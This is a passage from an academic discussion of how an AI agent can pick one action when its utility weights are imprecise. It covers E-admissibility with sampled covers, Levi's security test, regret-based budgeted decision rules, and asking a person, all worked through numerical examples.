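Wang considers the objection that the ensemble is just robust optimisation, which engineers already use to handle uncertain weights. Wang replies that robust optimisation assumes there is a correct but unknown set of weights, while the ensemble assumes there isn't one. This difference affects how the agent should learn, though not which options are E-admissible under a given set of weights. More data should narrow the range of weights if the range represents ignorance, but if it represents permissible trade-offs, it should change only when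 people change their minds about what is permissible.

If developers set these weights directly, the ensemble avoids the errors that reward models learn from shared data, but someone must still decide which trade-offs are permissible. Wang offers the ensemble as an untested conceptual proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. It is also unsuitable for some fast decisions. A self-driving car, for example, may face many hard choices on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous.

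## Picking one action from an approximate choice set

The agent can take only one action, but its choice set often contains several. It can pick one arbitrarily, apply a second criterion, narrow the set to a short list or ask someone. Sampling errors matter more under some methods than others, because a method may favour the kind of option that the agent has missed or wrongly included.

### What the tolerance promises about one action

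Suppose S is a δ-cover drawn from M, and the agent takes an action d from opt^{2δ}(S). By definition, S contains a model s with

Eₛ(d) ≥ Eₛ(e) − 2δ for every rival e

Since s is also in M, d is within 2δ of the best option under at least one plausible utility function. This argument works without the cover, even if the agent has sampled only one model. The agent needs the cover to make sure that every E-admissible option is on the list it picks from.

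The promise concerns one plausible model, and the agent may do badly under the others. At c = 0.45, the options in the two-objective example have these shortfalls:

| Option | Smallest shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 |

E-admissibility depends only on the middle column. A is E-admissible, but at w = 0.3 it is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.7, so A could fall 0.4 short of the best action even if one of the plausible utility functions is the true one. C never falls more than 0.25 short, though it isn't E-admissible. If the true weight were 0.1, which is outside the plausible range, A would be 0.8 short.

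A cover gives the agent a second guarantee, and this one holds for every plausible model. Moving from a model to its neighbour in the sample changes the gap between two options by at most 2δ, so an option's largest shortfall over M is at most 2δ more than its largest shortfall over S. Suppose the agent samples the weights 0.4 and 0.6, so δ = 0.1. A's largest sampled shortfall is 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.4, and this equals A's actual largest shortfall over M. C's largest sampled shortfall is 0.15, which gives a bound of 0.35. The agent already has the values it needs to compute these bounds, so it might as well do so before acting.

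### An arbitrary pick

Levi holds in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) that an agent can choose an E-admissible option without judging it best under every permissible function. On this view, the agent may take the first option on its list or roll a die.

Sampling does little harm when the agent only has to pick one action. At c = 0.55, an agent that samples 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 overlooks C, but it then picks A or B, which are both permissible. Adding a tolerance makes the choice worse. At c = 0.45, a tolerance of 0.2 wrongly includes C, so an agent that picks at random from the three options takes a forbidden action a third of the time. An agent that plans to pick arbitrarily should therefore use no tolerance.

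Picking arbitrarily can cause trouble when the agent does it several times. In the earlier example, the two swaps between A and B cost 0.15 each and leave the agent with what it started with. Each swap is permissible on its own, so an agent that picks afresh each time may make both. Levi replies to a similar worry of Walley's that an agent that expects both decisions should consider them together. Swapping twice is then a single plan that is worse under every model than never swapping.

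This doesn't help if the second offer comes as a surprise. The agent could protect itself by breaking every tie with the same plausible model, but it would then behave as if it had only one utility function.

### Levi's second test

In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* (Levi 1982), the agent first keeps only the E-admissible options. It may then choose the one with the highest security level, which measures how bad things could get. If security means lowest expected utility, this is Γ-maximin applied only to the E-admissible options.

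At c = 0.55, all three options pass the first test and C wins the second, the security test. At c = 0.45, C still has the highest worst value but fails the first test, which leaves A and B tied at 0.3. Walley would allow the agent to apply the security test to all the maximal options, which would select C.

Levi leaves the definition of security to the agent's own values. Suppose a bet costs 0.5 and pays 1 if a certain tennis player wins, and the player's plausible probabilities of winning run from 3/8 to 5/8. Betting and refusing are both E-admissible. If security means the worst outcome, the bet's security level is −0.5, and the security test favors refusing, which has a level of 0. But the agent could treat "someone wins the match" as the bet's only outcome. The bet's security level is then anything from −1/8 to 1/8, so the test doesn't settle the choice.

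Levi denies that the test is a form of pessimism. The agent applies it only once expected utility can rule out no more options, and caring about security is a further value, not a pessimistic belief. Levi doesn't require agents to use the test.

The test can make the agent change its choice when an option it didn't choose disappears. At c = 0.45, it takes A or B from the full menu, but if B is unavailable it takes C over A. Bradley objects to this pattern, which resembles a diner switching from chicken to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. Levi accepts it as a result of having no overall ranking. In his theory, B's presence is relevant to whether the agent can choose C, because C is not best at any weight when B is available.

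Sampling errors can change which action the agent picks under this test. At c = 0.55, an agent that overlooks C takes A or B, so its largest possible shortfall rises from 0.15 to 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent includes C and picks it. But at c = 0.45, the same tolerance wrongly includes C, and the agent then picks it under the security test over the two options that belong in the choice set. This is likely to happen often, because compromise options tend to be nearly best under some plausible utility function and to have high worst-case values.

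When S is a cover, this mistake has a limited effect: the lowest value of the agent's pick is at most δ below that of the option Levi's test would select from the exact choice set. This follows because sampling raises an option's lowest value by at most δ and opt^{2δ}(S) contains every E-admissible option. If the agent wants to follow Levi exactly and can write its models as linear inequalities, it can use one linear program to check whether its favourite is E-admissible before acting, and move on to the next option if it isn't.

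### A short list chosen by regret

The agent could also rank the E-admissible options by how much of the model set supports them, using the measures from Jansen and colleagues, and keep the top few. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that scoring options one at a time may fill the list with near-duplicates, or leave out a whole group of similar options because they split the support among themselves. Their rules evaluate the list as a whole.

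A decision rule is k-budgeted if it never returns more than k options. Nakharutai and colleagues start from the regret of keeping d when e was available, which is the most that e could lead by under any model:

r(d, e) = max over m of Eₘ(e) − Eₘ(d)

They then score a list L in one of two ways:

- In the minimax version, the agent commits to an option on L, and an opponent replies with the most damaging option outside it. The score is the smallest regret the agent can ensure.
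- In the maximin version, the opponent picks an outside option first, and the agent responds with the option on L that has the least regret against it. The score is the regret when the opponent picks as well as possible.

The rule returns the lowest-scoring list of at most k options, choosing at random if several lists tie. But if the lowest score is negative, or the menu has at most k options, the rule returns the maximal options instead. A list L with a negative score contains all the maximal options, so the rule still returns at most k options.

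The regrets in the running example at c = 0.45 are:

| Option kept | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |

With a budget of one, the rule is ordinary minimax regret. The largest regret is 0.4 each for A and B and 0.25 for C, so the rule returns C. With a budget of two, the list {A, B} omits only C and scores 0.15, while any list containing C omits A or B and scores 0.25. The rule therefore returns A and B, dropping C as the budget grows. The two versions agree in both cases because they always coincide when the budget is one or one less than the size of the menu.

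At c = 0.55, a budget of one again gives C. A budget of two adds either A or B, but the score stays at 0.15.

Minimax regret has its own problem with changing menus, and here it is the reverse of Levi's:

| Menu at c = 0.45 | Levi's test | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | C | A |
| B, C | C | B |
| A, B, C | A or B | C |

Bradley notes the same reversal in a similar example. Minimax regret rejects C when it is paired with either rival but picks it from all three, because C is the only option that is never far behind either of the others.

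The scores assume that the chooser learns nothing about w before choosing from the list. If the chooser will know w by then, the relevant measure is the most that the best option on the list can fall short of the best on the menu, as with the portfolios of policies. By that measure, {A, B} is the better pair at c = 0.55, because it falls short by at most 0.05, while {A, C} can fall short by 0.15.

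Nakharutai and colleagues prove that both versions of the rule always return a maximal option when the budget is one. For larger budgets, they prove only that a best list can include at least one maximal option, so the others may not be maximal. They tested both versions on menus of 20 options, six of them maximal, with credal sets built from 20 random distributions over five states. With a budget of six, the minimax list contained only maximal options in 44% of 500 trials, and the maximin list did in all of them. When ten options were maximal and the budget was ten, the maximin score was negative in all 100 trials and the minimax score in 28.

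They recommend the maximin version when the agent has enough compute for it. The minimax version only requires sorting the regrets, but for the maximin version, checking whether any list of k options reaches a given score is NP-complete. This is manageable for small budgets. Building the list one option at a time works poorly. In the running example, this method would start with C and be unable to remove it later, and in the tests with six maximal options, it found the best maximin list in only 15% to 33% of trials.

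Sampling can lower the regrets but never raise them. If the sample is a cover, each regret is too low by at most 2δ, so the list with the lowest score on the sample has a true score within 2δ of the lowest possible. If the sample includes all the extreme points, the regrets are exact. But if the agent samples only 0.6 and 0.7 at c = 0.45, A beats both rivals at every sampled weight, so its score is negative and the rule returns A alone, even though A's true regret is 0.4.

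### Asking a person

Asking one question can reduce the agent's maximum loss more than any amount of sampling. Suppose the agent asks whether a full swing on the first objective matters at least as much as one on the second. If the answer is yes, w is between 0.5 and 0.7, and at c = 0.45, A is best throughout that range. If the answer is no, B is best throughout the remaining range. Even if asking lowers utility by 0.1 under every model, the agent loses at most 0.1, compared with up to 0.25 if it takes C without asking.

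Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can act at once, do nothing or ask a person to decide. When asking carries no penalty and the person never makes mistakes, asking is always at least as good as the other two options. An assistant that keeps only a best estimate never asks a person who makes mistakes, as in the earlier simulations. If asking carries a penalty, it doesn't ask even a person who never makes mistakes.

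The question also has an answer only if the person is committed to a single weight. Levi distinguishes imprecise judgments from indeterminate ones. An agent with an imprecise judgment is committed to one value but can't say exactly what it is, while an agent with an indeterminate judgment is clear about its own view and regards several values as permissible. Levi is writing about probabilities, but the distinction applies equally to weights. Careful questions can narrow down an imprecise weight, but if the weight is indeterminate, pressing the person for an answer only produces a value they weren't already committed to.

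Benavoli and colleagues model this second case as a person combining two utility functions with a weight that varies a little each time. Her reversals then look like mistakes, especially when the two functions disagree most about the options, so an assistant that keeps only a best estimate stops asking her. The assistant would do better to let her reply that she can't compare the options, and then pick one another way.

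Sampling can lead the agent to ask too rarely or too often. The agent that samples only 0.6 and 0.7 finds no disagreement about A, so it doesn't ask. When c = 0.72, C is best at every plausible weight, but an agent that samples 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 with a tolerance of 0.2 keeps all three options and asks someone to choose. If she picks A, she may get 0.42 less than she would from C.

### Too little guidance

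Critics often complain that permissive rules leave too much open. Nakharutai and colleagues give an example in which a program predicts which of three labels apply to an item. The plausible probabilities are 0.4 to 0.8 for the first label, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second and 0.1 to 0.7 for the third. The program gains utility for each label it gets right, and all eight possible predictions are maximal. E-admissibility doesn't narrow the set, because every range includes probabilities above and below one half, so each prediction is best under some combination. If the agent then picks arbitrarily or by security, one could say that the final choice depends entirely on this second step and not on the theory.

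Bradley replies that an agent that weakens its decision theory shouldn't be surprised by weaker advice. He would like a stricter rule, but finds that every one he considers violates some plausible principle. He also notes that moderate imprecision often still leaves only one admissible action. At c = 0.45, for instance, an agent whose weights run from 0.55 to 0.7 must take A.

This reply seems right, but only for options that are really E-admissible. The program in the example has no good reason to prefer one prediction, and a rule that returned just one would hide that. A choice set can also be large because the agent used a generous tolerance, and then its size partly reflects a lack of computation.

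Suppose the menu contains A, B and nine compromises with constant values of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.45. Only A and B are E-admissible. The agent divides the plausible weights into equal intervals, samples each midpoint and allows a tolerance of 2δ.

| Weights sampled | Tolerance | Compromises wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0 |

Sampling more weights removes the compromises, but it will never remove A or B. Before choosing a remedy, the agent should therefore check which options are best under some sampled model. If the options that aren't best under any of them are causing the trouble, the agent needs a larger sample or a linear program, and asking a person would waste her time. If several options are each best under some sampled model, more computation can't remove any of them. The agent then has to narrow its preferences by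 gathering evidence about the weights or asking about them. If the person's own weights are indeterminate, it has to fall back on a second criterion or an arbitrary pick.
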